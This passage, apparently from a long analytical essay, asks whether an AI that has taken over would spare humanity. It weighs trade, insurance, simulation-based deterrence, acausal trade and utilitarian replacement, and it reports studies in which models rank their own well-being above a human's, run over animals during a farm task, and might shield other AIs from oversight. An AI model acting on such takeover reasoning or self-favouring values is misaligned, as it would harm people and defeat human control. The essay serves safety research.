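Someone argued to Greenblatt that preserving humans exactly as they are is a narrow target even for a slightly nice AI. He disagreed, because he finds it quite natural for an AI not to upload people without their consent if they would regard that as death, and he thinks keeping them physically alive would take few additional resources. This is a good answer if the AI's niceness includes listening to what people want. But if the AI cared about humans the way an enthusiastic breeder cares about dogs, it would have no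 reason to ask them before changing them.

### Small preferences that point the other way

If a trillionth of an agent's concern is enough to save humanity, an equally small wish to do harm might be enough to ruin it. One of Christiano's readers asked why an AI with a tiny wish to protect weak beings wouldn't also have tiny wishes to watch its enemies suffer or exercise arbitrary power over others. The reader thought that, from a purely selfish point of view, being killed might be better than the combined result of all these wishes.

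Christiano agreed that an AI might well want things for humans that humans wouldn't want. He was arguing only against the idea that it would be so indifferent to people that it used them for their atoms. He thought spite was much less likely in AIs than in humans, because it is hard to see what a system would gain from it during training. The reader replied that spite might develop when several AIs train against one another, or when a developer tries to teach an AI a sense of justice.

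Small preferences about Earth are easier to reconcile with human survival than small preferences about humans. Greenblatt told the commenter with the peaches that the agent could remake Earth and still keep people alive. That reply is enough if the agent wants to turn the planet into a data centre, but not if it wants humans themselves to be different, or gone.

For those cases, Greenblatt relies on the AI reflecting on its values. He thinks training might leave an AI with a specific urge to do something fatal to people, but he expects that after reflection it would settle on something less specific than an urge about the humans alive now. The same reflection could remove an equally specific fondness for them. His reply therefore favours humans only if the AI's kindness is general to begin with, such as respect for any existing being, and its hostility is specific.

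Developers train AIs to be helpful and to avoid harm, and people who write about humanity rarely wish for its end. This gives some reason to expect that more of these small preferences would favour human survival than oppose it. There is much less reason to expect that they would lead to a life people would choose, because an AI could satisfy many sincere preferences about humans by keeping them alive and controlling what they do.

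### Horses, wildlife, conquered peoples and aliens

Humans have great power over other animals and often a little concern for them, so both sides use our record as evidence.

The number of horses fell sharply after the invention of the car. Soares observes that the remaining horses survive because some people like having them around, and he agrees that an AI that liked having humans around in the same way wouldn't kill them. The example supports the idea that a small population could survive. But most horse owners care about their horses a great deal, and they choose which ones breed. The mild goodwill that other people feel towards horses would not be enough to pay for keeping many of them.

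Wild animals are a better test of weak concern, and the results are mixed. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that endangered species are mainly those that are hard to save, because people may not notice their decline, fail to coordinate, or suffer damage from them, as farmers do from elephants. It adds that a superintelligence would have much less trouble with these problems. A sceptical reader answered that AIs trained on human data would inherit our bad record, and that concern matters only if it is strong enough to produce results. Another replied that people do put some effort into saving endangered species, and that a similar fraction of an AI's resources would be plenty for us.

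An agent could also hardly fail to notice humanity, because there is only one, whereas people have millions of species to keep track of. However, a reserve, like the zoo with its pandas, usually exists to preserve a species rather than each of its members. Wardens may shoot some of a herd so that the rest have enough to eat.

According to the post, farm animals and conquered peoples have suffered because others could extract value from them. A superintelligence wouldn't need human meat or labour, so it would have no similar reason to mistreat us. This is a sound reply to the comparison with farms, unless the agent wants humans for a particular feature, as in the symmetry example.

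It works less well for conquered peoples, because conquerors often wanted land. The United States set aside reservations for Native Americans, usually on land that settlers had less use for, and then took much of that land when settlers wanted more. Tribes held about 138 million acres in 1887, when Congress passed a law dividing their land into private plots, and about 48 million in 1934. Whatever concern the stronger side had gave way when the land was a large part of what it hoped to own. An agent with billions of galaxies would be under much less pressure to take what humans need, but an agent that still depended on Earth's mines and power stations would be more like the settlers.

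Greenblatt also asks what a powerful humanity would do if it found aliens who wanted to keep living on their planet and did not want it turned into computronium (matter arranged to do as much computing as possible). He doubts that we would do anything to them as bad as killing them.

Some readers were less sure. One thought we would upload the aliens whether or not they wanted it, because the same matter could then support far more minds, and that we would forbid them to build a superintelligence. Another imagined a planet of conscious beings whose ordinary morality required them to build a paperclip maximiser and let it turn them all, including their children, into paperclips. That reader predicted that many humans would demand violent intervention.

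The humans who invaded that planet would act out of strong concern for the children. Those with only a slight interest in aliens would probably leave them alone. So more concern can mean more interference, which matters if an agent's moral views differ from ours. All of these predictions are about people who have never met an alien and who currently give up nothing by leaving aliens alone.

### How today's models value human lives

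Researchers can at least test how current AIs choose between human lives and other things. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave language models two descriptions of the world at a time, asked which they preferred and allowed only the answers A or B. They asked each question in both orders and used the answers to estimate how much each model valued each outcome. In their model, the value of an outcome $x$ varies around an average $\mu(x)$ with a spread of $\sigma(x)$, and the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

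$$P(x\succ y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(x)-\mu(y)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\sigma^2(y)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ turns the scaled difference into a probability, using the bell curve. Larger language models gave answers that fitted this pattern better, so their choices looked more like those of an agent with a consistent goal.

To find exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues varied the quantities and fitted a curve, $U(N)=a\ln N+b$, to the value of $N$ lives or other goods. One Japanese life is worth $b_J$ on this scale, because $\ln 1=0$. The number of American lives with the same value is therefore

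$$N=e^{(b_J-b_A)/a_A},$$

where $a_A$ and $b_A$ describe the curve for American lives. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the answer was about ten. GPT-4o also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, and the well-being of other AIs above that of some humans.

The shape of the curve may matter more to the thin-slice argument than the ranking of nationalities. With a logarithmic curve, going from one life to 10,000 adds as much value as going from 10,000 to 100 million. An agent that really valued lives this way would have a strong reason to keep a small population and a much weaker reason to keep billions.

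Critics doubted that the answers revealed such values. When one of them reworded the question, GPT-4o mini chose saving lives over receiving 30 dollars more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and its preferences between nationalities and religions became much weaker. GPT-4o consistently rated human lives as equal when other researchers let it give a neutral answer. Mazeika himself said that the exchange rates moved much closer to one when models could reason before choosing. The unequal rates therefore seem to come from snap answers to a forced question, and are weak evidence of what a model would do after thinking.

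*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' values stay the same from one task to another. Five models chose between 50 outcomes, including deaths prevented, sums of money, animals saved and changes to the AI itself. They answered either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order was stable, with saving lives ranked above receiving money and receiving money above owing it. But for the typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across contexts was 2.47 times the lowest.

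A shift of that size would rarely decide whether an agent spares humanity, because published estimates of how much it would give up by doing so differ by a factor of a thousand. A change in how the agent ranks outcomes could be more serious. When the task was a school essay, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death in six of seven world regions. It did so in two regions when the task was a video script, and in none for the other tasks.

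Models also tend to be generous with money. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and both get nothing if the other player refuses. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie* (2026) reports that models often offer more than they need to, especially to humans, and suggests that training for niceness is the cause. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that most models prefer equal splits and dislike inequality more than people in similar experiments do. But when the researchers hid the social context, the models shifted towards maximising the payoff. An agent that thought of Earth as a quantity of matter, rather than as somebody's home, might make the same shift.

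Some models' choices look more like following rules than trading lives at an exchange rate. *ABHBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) put 12 mostly older models in the role of an android. When sacrificing another android would save a human, every model chose to do so at least 94 per cent of the time. But seven of the 12 usually refused to kill an android to obtain information needed for human safety, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 agreed less than 1 per cent of the time. A similar reluctance to kill humans would protect them better than giving their lives a small weight in a calculation, though in this test the reluctance to kill androids made the models less willing to act for humans' benefit.

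The closest test of a slight concern competing with a goal is *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), which looks at concern for animals. Nine models drove tractors on a simulated farm and had to harvest as much corn as they could. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without penalty or swerve around it, which usually used 2 units of fuel out of about 200. The tractors carried more than enough fuel to finish the harvest without killing any animals.

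Five of the six models tested with reasoning killed less than 6 per cent of the animals when the instructions mentioned that the team would also be scored on its morality, but all six killed more than 84 per cent when that line was left out. Even with the morality line, adding four lines about how the tractor worked raised the rate from 4 to 39 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models could avoid the animals, since they avoided nearly all the rocks, which damaged the tractor. Every model killed wild animals more often than farm animals, and Brazilek and colleagues suspect that the models were protecting the farmer's property.

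Two units of fuel are about 1 per cent of the supply, and a model that won't give up 1 per cent might still give up a billionth. Models may also care more about people than about opossums. But the result weakens the hope that models will show concern whenever doing so takes few resources. These models behaved well when their instructions made morality part of the task, and an agent that had taken over the world would have nobody giving it instructions.

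Any kindness AIs have may also extend to other AIs. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) placed five models in situations where another AI was struggling or in apparent distress. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most considerate overall, and was more considerate when helping took less away from its own work, as the thin-slice argument would predict. It also favoured models from its own family. The researchers can't tell whether this is real concern or a habit of avoiding anything that looks like harm. They also worry that AIs that care about one another might protect each other from human oversight, which could make a takeover easier.

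In most of these tests, the model can only choose between options the researchers wrote down. None of the tests lets it replace a person with something it would like better, the choice Soares expects a powerful agent to face. The developers were also satisfied enough with these models to release them. An AI that seized power would have overridden what people wanted on something very important, so its concern for them is likely to be weaker, or stranger, than the average model's.

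## Could trade, usefulness or outside parties give the agent a reason?

An agent with no concern for humans might still keep some alive if it gained something by doing so. The value $W$ would then come from a benefit such as their work, their use as a backup, or payment from an outside party that wants them alive.

### Comparative advantage

People who expect trade to save humanity usually rely on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. The economist David Ricardo set it out in 1817, and Yudkowsky illustrates it in the MIRI essay with two imaginary countries that eat hot dogs in buns.

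| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 |

Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. Suppose instead that Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, which takes 25 hours, while Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs in 45 hours. They swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, and each has what it wanted. Trade saves Freedonia one hour and Sylvania five.

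Freedonia and Sylvania both gain from trade because they give up different numbers of buns to make a hot dog. In the time each takes to make one, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania 1.5, so both are better off if Sylvania gives Freedonia a hot dog in exchange for two buns.

The calculation assumes that both countries continue to exist. Yudkowsky points out that the principle compares trade only with no trade, not with taking the other party's land. If Freedonia could seize Sylvania's farms and bakeries and staff them with copies of its own workers, it would gain up to 50 hours of work, whereas trading saves it one hour. Its workers could make Sylvania's 45 hot dogs in 27 hours, and it would not have to hand over any buns.

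Comparative advantage means a person always has something to sell, but the price may not cover their food. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but for most owners the work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them. An agent that is free to do as it likes with people will keep them as workers only if their work is worth more to it than what it could otherwise produce with the resources that keep them alive.

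A human worker would need much more sunlight than a digital one. Crops use sunlight so inefficiently that feeding one 100-watt body takes at least 10,000 watts of sunlight. Solar panels that convert a fifth of this light would supply 2,000 watts of electricity. Arbital estimates that a human-equivalent mind would need about 4 watts, so the panels could power about 500 digital workers. Even if each one needed a hundred times as much power, the agent could run five of them on the sunlight that feeds one person.

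### A ruler that lives off human output

An agent that has only just become powerful may still need people to run its mines and power stations. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, models an agent that gives no weight to human welfare but needs something humans own, such as zinc for its paperclips. If governments can punish theft without too much harm to themselves, the agent buys the zinc. Thompson then considers three situations in which the agent is too strong to punish.

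In one of them, several equally strong agents each control a territory, and people can move some of their production from one to another. The local agent can take everything, or it can take just part and leave people enough to make staying worthwhile. Let $S$ be what it gets in the period when it takes everything, $s$ what it gets in each later period once people have left, and $T$ what it gets in every period if it takes only part. Let $\delta$, between 0 and 1, be how much it values the next period relative to this one. Taking part is at least as good if

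$$\frac{T}{1-\delta}\ge S+\frac{\delta s}{1-\delta},\qquad\text{or}\qquad \delta\ge\frac{S-T}{S-s}.$$

If $S$ is 100, $T$ is 60 and $s$ is 20, the agent holds back as long as it values the next period at least half as much as this one.

The same inequality applies when one agent rules everywhere and nobody can leave. Here $s$ is low because people who have lost everything have little reason to produce more. Thompson borrows this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a settled ruler robs its subjects less than a passing bandit because it expects to tax them again. Thompson expects a digital agent to be patient, since it can keep backups and has no natural lifespan. By the same reasoning, making an AI short-sighted to keep it safe could make it a more destructive thief.

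In Thompson's bleakest case, the agent has a single chance to take from humans, and the humans respond by making only enough zinc for themselves, so there is little to steal. The agent can ignore them and spend its time elsewhere, which is worth $I$, or pay in advance for zinc that will be worth $E$ when it arrives. It pays if $\beta E\ge I$, where $\beta$ is its discount factor for the wait. If $E$ is 50 and $I$ is 40, $\beta$ must be at least 0.8. If the agent is less patient than that, it leaves the humans alone and they live at subsistence.

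Humans don't need to trust the agent, because it pays first. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on their book's website, that a superintelligence would have no practical reason to keep its word, since humans could not punish it for breaking it. Thompson's ruler doesn't need to be honest either, because taking only part of what people make is in the ruler's own interest.

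All three cases assume that humans produce something the agent cannot produce better with the same resources. Thompson defends this assumption with comparative advantage. The agent may be better than people at making zinc, but its computing power is worth more on problems such as interstellar engineering. This is a good reason not to use the agent's best minds for mining, but it could give that work to simple machines. Thompson also doesn't count what the agent could do with the land and energy that people use.

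Suppose machines on the humans' land would bring the agent 90 in each later period instead of 20. For the agent to hold back, $\delta$ would now have to be at least $40/10=4$, which is impossible. Whenever $s$ is greater than $T$, the agent takes everything, and the more patient it is, the more it gains. The credit case fails similarly. The agent in that case ignores people at subsistence because they have almost nothing worth stealing, but they would still occupy land and receive sunlight that it could use.

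Rivals may not help much either. People who flee to a rival can't take a zinc deposit with them, and the rival needs some reason to let them in. Thompson suggests that a rival might take less because it needs little zinc, is more benevolent or is better at stealing. Only benevolence would clearly give it a reason to keep people who were no longer useful.

Thompson briefly considers an agent that needs nothing from humans but harms them as a side effect. Humans might pay it to do less damage, and would be willing to pay more if the damage were greater. The economist Ronald Coase similarly argued that people near a factory could pay its owner to pollute less. But an agent that needs nothing from humans has no use for the payment. Thompson's results therefore apply best to a period when the agent can already rob people but still depends on their work. It would then want many workers rather than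 a token population, and would need fewer of them as its machines improved.

### Humans as insurance

People might also be useful for repairs. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask whether natural selection among AIs could favour helping humans for this reason. In their model, families of AI copies, called lineages, compete to reproduce. A copy can use all its resources to reproduce, or devote a fraction $c$ of them to a service to humans. Because the copies in a lineage share software and infrastructure, a failure can hit all of them at once, with probability $p$ in each cycle of training and deployment. Humans then try to restore the copies that helped them.

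A lineage that never helps humans grows fastest in normal times. But if it cannot repair itself and humans never restore an unhelpful copy by mistake, the first shared failure destroys it. A lineage in which some copies help humans can therefore do better in the long run, even though no copy cares about people or plans for failure.

Let $s$ now be the accuracy of human repairs, meaning the probability that humans restore a helpful copy, with $1-s$ the probability that they restore an unhelpful one. Let $h$ be the lineage's own capacity for repair, as a fraction of what humans provide. If repairs are the only reward, selection favours a helpful share of

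$$f=\frac{p}{c}-(1-p)\frac{1-s}{2s-1}-(1-p)\frac{h}{2s-1},$$

or zero if this is negative, and one if it is above one. The first term is the insurance value of helping. The others subtract the protection that unhelpful copies get anyway, from human mistakes and from the lineage's own repairs.

If the chance of failure is 2 per cent and the service takes 10 per cent of a copy's resources, at most 20 per cent of copies help humans. That share falls to zero when human accuracy is below about 86 per cent, even if the AIs cannot repair themselves at all. It also falls to zero when the AIs can do about a fifth as much repair as humans can, even if human accuracy is perfect, so the incentive can disappear long before AIs are as good at repairs as people are.

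Growth in the number of AIs can also remove this incentive, even if no AI becomes more capable or more hostile. Suppose humans can carry out only a fixed amount of repair, with perfect accuracy, and $h$ starts at 5 per cent, so that about 15 per cent of copies help. If the number of AIs grows slightly more than fourfold, each copy can expect only about a quarter as much human repair, $h$ passes 20 per cent, and selection no longer favours any help. If the AIs can keep multiplying without human repairs, the incentive eventually disappears for good.

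Lineages could also use resources to repair themselves. Once self-repair protects them more than using the same resources on humans, selection switches entirely to self-repair. People may also stop doing their part, because checking which AIs were helpful takes effort, and those who don't check still get much of the benefit.

People are safer when the AIs depend on them completely for repairs than when the AIs can do some repairs themselves. If the AIs cannot repair themselves at all, a shrinking human population leaves them exposed to the next failure. The number of AIs then collapses, they do less harm, and humans can recover. Lo and Zhao prove that, under their assumptions, the human population cannot dwindle to nothing in this case. They also ran 1,000 simulations, all from the same starting point, with AIs that could partly repair themselves. In 52 per cent of them, humans got onto a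 path of lasting growth within ten generations, helped by early failures that slowed the growth of the AIs. Lo and Zhao chose the input values to illustrate the model, so 52 per cent is not a forecast.

A single maximising agent has no competitors and does not evolve, but it could want the same insurance. If there is a probability $q$ that all its systems fail and people then restart it, those people are worth a fraction $q$ of everything it expects to own. Unlike a fixed liking for humans, this value grows with the agent's resources. Even an agent with linear returns would give up a billionth of its resources for people who reduced its risk of permanent failure by more than one in a billion.

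People would be an odd choice of backup, because the agent could instead hide repair machines of several different designs in distant places. The machines would need no farmland and would be built to restart the agent if it failed. People might well decide to leave it switched off, or to build something to replace it.

### Humans as objects of study

An agent that expected to meet other civilisations might want to study humanity as its best available example of how evolved species think, how they bargain and what sort of AIs they build.

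A large village would have enough people for most of this. A random sample of 1,000 people is enough to estimate a percentage to within about three points, and a sample of 10,000 narrows that to about one point. To keep a population going, conservation biologists have traditionally suggested at least 50 breeding individuals to avoid serious inbreeding in the short term, and 500 to preserve genetic variety for longer. The agent could manage with fewer if it had frozen embryos.

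Eight billion people are still only one example of a civilisation. To find out how often species like ours build agents like itself, the agent would do better to simulate many histories with different starting points. It might keep a few real people to check that the simulated ones behaved realistically, but after confirming this it would have little left to learn from them. Uploads are also better subjects than living people, because the agent can repeat an experiment on the same person from exactly the same state. Curiosity could therefore lead the agent to keep a small population alive for a while, or to keep only a library of scans.

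### Aliens who might pay

Other civilisations could value humans for their own sake. Suppose the agent spreads through space and eventually meets aliens who care about other evolved species and offer it resources in exchange for humans. If the agent foresees this, it has a reason to keep some humans alive to trade.

A set of brain scans would take the fewest resources to keep. Keeping people alive would be worth the extra resources only if buyers offered enough more for them. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of meeting aliens who would give 90 galaxies for scans and 100 for people who had lived on without a break. Keeping people alive then adds one galaxy to the agent's expected income. That would justify a month's delay, which would lose the agent a quarter of a galaxy, but not a year's delay, which would lose it three.

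The sale would also be a long way off. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, argues that the nearest expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, because if such civilisations were more common, one would already have taken Earth. Even if they and the agent set off towards each other today at nearly the speed of light, they would not meet for 50 million years. An impatient agent would ignore a sale that distant, and even a patient one would find it easier to store scans of people than to look after living people for all that time.

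Soares takes alien buyers more seriously than most other outside rescuers. In comments on Matolcsi's post, he wrote that he would still summarise the outcome as AIs killing everyone, with a caveat about aliens who might pay for our brain states. He also warned that buyers with motives other than kindness might remake people to suit themselves.

Even kind aliens would give AIs a reason to take captives if the aliens bought any captives on offer. They could avoid this by paying extra for people whom the agent had never harmed, which would also give the agent a reason to keep living people rather than scans. But the aliens would have to establish what had happened on Earth tens of millions of years earlier, and the agent could have forged the evidence.

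### A test the agent cannot recognise

Matolcsi's main proposal is that humans themselves compensate the agent. Rolf Nelson suggested an earlier version of this idea on a mailing list in 2007, and Bostrom discussed it briefly in *Superintelligence* under the name "anthropic capture".

1. In some possible worlds, humanity builds an AI that shares its aims and goes on to settle a large part of the universe.
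2. People there simulate many societies that are about to build a powerful AI. The simulations are good enough to fool an AI that has only just taken over.
3. If a simulated AI spares the humans around it, and alters itself so that it can never harm them, the simulators give it ten real planets. It must do this before it is clever enough to work out where it is. An AI that harms people, or first tries to find out whether its world is real, gets at best a server to run on.
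4. An AI that takes over our world cannot tell whether it is in one of these simulations, so it spares us in case it is.

Let $p$ be the probability the agent gives to being in such a test, $b$ the reward for passing, and $c$ what it gives up by sparing humans if its world is real. It spares them if

$$pb>(1-p)c.$$

If sparing Earth means giving up one planet and the reward is ten planets, sparing it is worthwhile only if the agent thinks there is more than a 1 in 11 chance that it is being tested in a simulation. If the agent also loses three galaxies through a year's delay, ten planets are far too few. Matolcsi accepts this and suggests that the simulators find out how much each AI expects to lose and offer it considerably more. He thinks the agent would lose at most a hundred-millionth of its reachable resources through a year's delay, even allowing for territory that aliens might claim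 first.

Matolcsi says he would personally give ten planets to an AI that left everyone alone, reducing the number in proportion to how many people it killed. He would still give two planets to an AI that permanently left some human population alive and free, or that killed everyone physically but ran them as conscious uploads. If an agent had to give up one planet in any of these cases, it would keep a small population in return for two only if it thought the chance that it was being tested was above one in three. The offer therefore gives the agent a much stronger reason to spare everyone than to keep a small population.

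In an earlier essay against relying on decision theory (the study of rational choice) to save humanity, Soares argued that the agent has no particular reason to think simulators would reward kindness to humans rather than something else. Matolcsi replies that an agent wondering who would simulate Earth at this exact moment would soon think of humanity's descendants. AIs that had replaced humanity might be interested too, but he thinks they would have no more reason to run the simulation than humans would.

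A commenter argued that such an AI could respond by running its own simulations after winning, in which young AIs that ignored humans got the reward. If it had been very likely to win from the start, it could easily run more of them than humanity could. Matolcsi answered that the rewards take far more resources than the simulations. Some humans would give many planets to save one Earth. An AI with linear returns would not outbid them, because it would gain only one planet by having its younger self destroy Earth.

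Soares also argued that an agent could recognise the real world, because it contains far more computing power than any simulation that humans could run. Matolcsi agrees about humans with today's technology, but argues that a civilisation with the resources of whole galaxies could fool the AI much more effectively, for example by tampering with its senses and reasoning, or by letting life evolve on real planets under artificial skies.

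Several critics, including Soares, thought the number of simulations was a distraction, and for a maximising agent they are right. Such an agent gains as much from one simulation that yields ten million planets as from a million that yield ten each. Matolcsi agreed, but thought the first AI to take over might reason less carefully and be swayed by the number of simulations. He also admitted that "bamboozle" was the wrong word, since the offer involves no trick. Humans in worlds that go well give planets in exchange for the survival of humans in worlds that don't.

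Nobody alive today can force the simulators to keep Matolcsi's promise. One commenter compared it to a child's vow to spend all their money on comic books if they ever got rich, which the adult would ignore. Matolcsi thought an adult probably would keep a solemn promise to spend a hundred-millionth of their wealth on action figures. The agent could not be sure whether the simulators would keep the promise. If it thought there was an even chance that they would, the ten planets would be worth five to it, and it would spare Earth if it put the chance that it was being tested above one in six.

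### Trade between agents that never meet

Matolcsi regards his offer as a form of acausal trade, in which two agents cooperate without communicating, because each can predict what the other will do. For example, two identical copies of an agent might be in separate rooms, each with a button that takes $1 from the copy that presses it and gives $10 to the other. Since they reason identically, they will both press or both refuse, so pressing leaves each of them $9 better off.

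Soares accepts that agents could cooperate like this, but denies that it makes them generous. If the other room held a machine that always pressed its button, the agent would keep its dollar and take the ten. A paperclip maximiser likewise gives humans something only if it gets more paperclips as a result. The other side's payment has to depend on what the agent does. People who release an AI without understanding it can't arrange that, because they can't tell in advance whether it will betray them. Humans in a world where things went well might be able to arrange it with superintelligent help.

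These other worlds could be real. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of reality. If humanity keeps control in some branches, the survivors could build paperclips there for any AI that spares humans in another branch. Let $q$ be the share of branches in which humans succeed. For a paperclip maximiser with linear returns, the trade is worthwhile if the payment $P$ in each successful branch satisfies

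$$P>\frac{1-q}{q}\,c.$$

This is the same condition as in the simulation test, with $q$ in place of $p$. A month's delay in each of the other branches would lose the agent about 17 trillionths of its resources, and the table shows the smallest transfer that would make up for this loss.

| Share of branches where humans succeed | Share of their resources the survivors must pay |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.15 billionths |
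| 1 in a million | 17 millionths |
| 1 in 10 billion | 17 per cent |
| 1 in $2^{75}$ | 600 billion times everything they have |

The last row uses an example from Soares, who imagined that humanity was 75 coin tosses away from success, each decided by a quantum event. That gives about $2^{75}$ losing branches for each winning one. This is about $4\times10^{22}$, roughly the number of stars within reach, so survivors who traded away everything they had could secure only about one star for each losing branch.

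Soares thinks the share could be this small, even if people today reasonably give humanity a 20 per cent chance. Someone may be unsure whether a large number is prime, but the answer is the same in every branch. Similarly, if alignment is too hard for a civilisation like ours, humans may fail in nearly every branch that starts from the present.

Greenblatt and Matolcsi both replied that small accidents have large effects. Greenblatt supposed that Soares's work reduces the risk of an AI takeover by one part in ten billion. A quantum accident could have decided whether someone like Soares was born, so humanity's chances must vary between branches by far more than one part in $2^{75}$. Soares agreed that 75 coin tosses could change a lot over 50 years. His best guess was that, in the worlds where Earth is doomed, 75 tosses would no longer be enough to save it.

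Survivors in branches that split off long ago would also have many more lost populations to rescue, and less reason to see them as their own people. Greenblatt's example gives only a lower limit. He conceded that trade would be difficult if humans succeeded in just one branch in ten billion. At those odds, as the table shows, even a month's delay would take a sixth of everything the survivors owned.

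The survivors might also have better uses for their resources. Soares suspects that one large flourishing civilisation is worth more than two half its size, in which case using resources to rescue another branch would be a waste. He adds that AIs in other branches would make competing offers, and that the survivors would have to work out whether the AI that took over a lost branch had the goal of making paperclips or giant gold obelisks. Matolcsi replies that the survivors could simulate how such AIs arise and offer to advance a representative mixture of their goals. Not everyone would have to agree to the deal, because a minority could provide the resources from their own share.

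Greenblatt guesses that evolved species, rather than AIs, control about half of all resources across the universe, and that many of them would give up a moderate amount to save themselves or others from extermination. He expects this to be enough to prevent the worst slaughter even if they controlled only a thousandth. This is a guess about the values of beings nobody has met, but the amount needed is small unless successful branches are extremely rare.

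The AI that takes over must also be willing to trade in this way. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that acausal reasoning can be the best policy by an agent's own standards without helping it gain resources. Competition might therefore produce an agent that cares only about what its actions cause, and such an agent would get nothing from paperclips in another branch. It might still respond to a simulation test, because it could expect to collect that reward itself. But Matolcsi allows that it might dismiss the whole idea, as many shrewd politicians would.

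The people who would have to give up planets also disagree about whether to do it. Matolcsi would give up ten planets in a world that went well to save one Earth in a world that didn't, because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die. A total utilitarian would refuse, because those ten planets could have been full of happy people.

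## Would an agent that maximises moral value keep humans?

A total utilitarian agent would not trade ten planets for one Earth if the planets could hold more happy people. It has a similar reason not to leave humans even a small part of Earth, because it could use that part to support other beings, some of which might get far more well-being from it than humans do.

Robert Nozick raised this difficulty in 1974 with the "utility monster", a being that always gains more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. Utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone to it. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) use a more neutral term, "super-beneficiary", for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They list nine ways in which digital minds could become one.

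Digital minds may need less energy than human bodies, don't fall ill, and might think thousands of times faster, fitting thousands of years of experience into one calendar year. They could also differ from us in what they feel and want. A few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, while no single meal gains it nearly as many, so evolution may have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures. Engineers could design digital minds without that imbalance. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, they could even build a mind whose only desire is already satisfied, such as the desire that there be at least fourteen stars.

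*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post written for Arb Research, argues that fast reproduction doesn't belong on the list of nine, because the number of digital minds wouldn't show that they turn resources into well-being more efficiently. The author also doubts that one conscious mind can feel more intense pleasure than any other could, and asks for better evidence that digital minds would need fewer resources to run. On Arbital's rough figures, though, the sunlight that feeds one person could power about 500 digital minds, and this advantage doesn't depend on their being happier than we are.

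### One case, several theories

Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, supposes that the resources needed for one happy human could instead support ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times the human's well-being. Suppose a happy human life is worth 10 units and requires one share of resources. Suppose also that the agent has a billion shares and could leave 10,000 of them to 10,000 humans.

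On the total view, humans would get 100,000 units from those shares, which is $W$ in the preservation condition, and super-beneficiaries would get 100 million, which is the opportunity cost. The opportunity cost is larger, so the agent takes the shares. Its returns are linear, so having more galaxies wouldn't change that.

Hong assumes that digital minds can have well-being, which is an open question. On the total view, with these numbers, the agent would keep humans only if it thought there was less than a one in a thousand chance that digital minds have any well-being.

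| Theory | One share used for a human | The same share used for ten super-beneficiaries | Favours replacement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 10 | 10,000 | Yes |
| Prioritarian view (square root of each life's well-being) | 3.2 | 316 | Yes |
| Critical-level view (new lives, level of 50) | −40 | 9,500 | Yes |
| Average view (new lives) | Lowers the average | Keeps the average at 1,000 | Yes |
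| Diminishing value of population (new lives) | Lowers the average and adds little for numbers | Keeps the average and adds little for numbers | Yes |
| Strict person-affecting view, before super-beneficiaries exist | 10, if the human is already alive | 0 | No |
| Strict person-affecting view, once they exist | 10, if the human is already alive | 10,000 | Yes, if it adds up gains and losses |

On the average view, 10,000 humans among about ten billion super-beneficiaries would lower the average by about 0.001. With ten times as many shares, the drop would be only a tenth as large, but the agent would still prefer not to create the humans, even if they needed no resources.

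Critical-level views subtract a fixed amount from each life's well-being before adding up the results. If that amount is 50, a human life worth 10 counts as a loss. If it is 5, the life counts as a gain, but that person's share of resources would still do 1,990 times as much good if super-beneficiaries had it. Only a level above 1,000 would rule out creating super-beneficiaries. Hong points out that anyone who accepted a level that high should also want humanity to go extinct.

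On both views, if the theory counts everyone who ever lives, people who are already alive have more protection than people who might be born. Killing them would make their lives shorter and worse without removing those lives from the average or cancelling the amount subtracted for them. If the agent had no other use for their resources, it would let them live but prevent births.

Thornley (2024), in *Critical-set views, biographical identity, and the long term*, argues that questions about where one life ends and another begins give us reason to reject views that subtract a constant from the value of each life, and to accept the total view. Digital minds would make those questions harder. With a constant of 50 units, the agent would subtract 500 units for ten copies that run one after another if they count as ten lives, but only 50 if they count as one.

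On other views, such as one developed by the philosopher Thomas Hurka, extra people matter a great deal in a small population and hardly at all in a very large one. Let the value of $n$ lives be their average well-being multiplied by

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000\,n}{n+1{,}000{,}000}.$$

Adding a human who needs no resources then improves the outcome if there are fewer than about 10,000 super-beneficiaries, and worsens it if there are more. An agent with enough resources to support more than that would therefore not keep humans, even if they needed none of those resources.

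Prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, which reduces the super-beneficiaries' advantage in the example from a thousandfold to a hundredfold. Stroppa, in *The Monstrous Conclusion*, goes further and sets an upper limit that the moral importance of one individual's welfare can approach but never reach. This avoids the conclusion that, for any population, a single enormously happy individual would be better. But it does not save the human in Hong's case, because each of the ten super-beneficiaries still counts for at least as much as the human.

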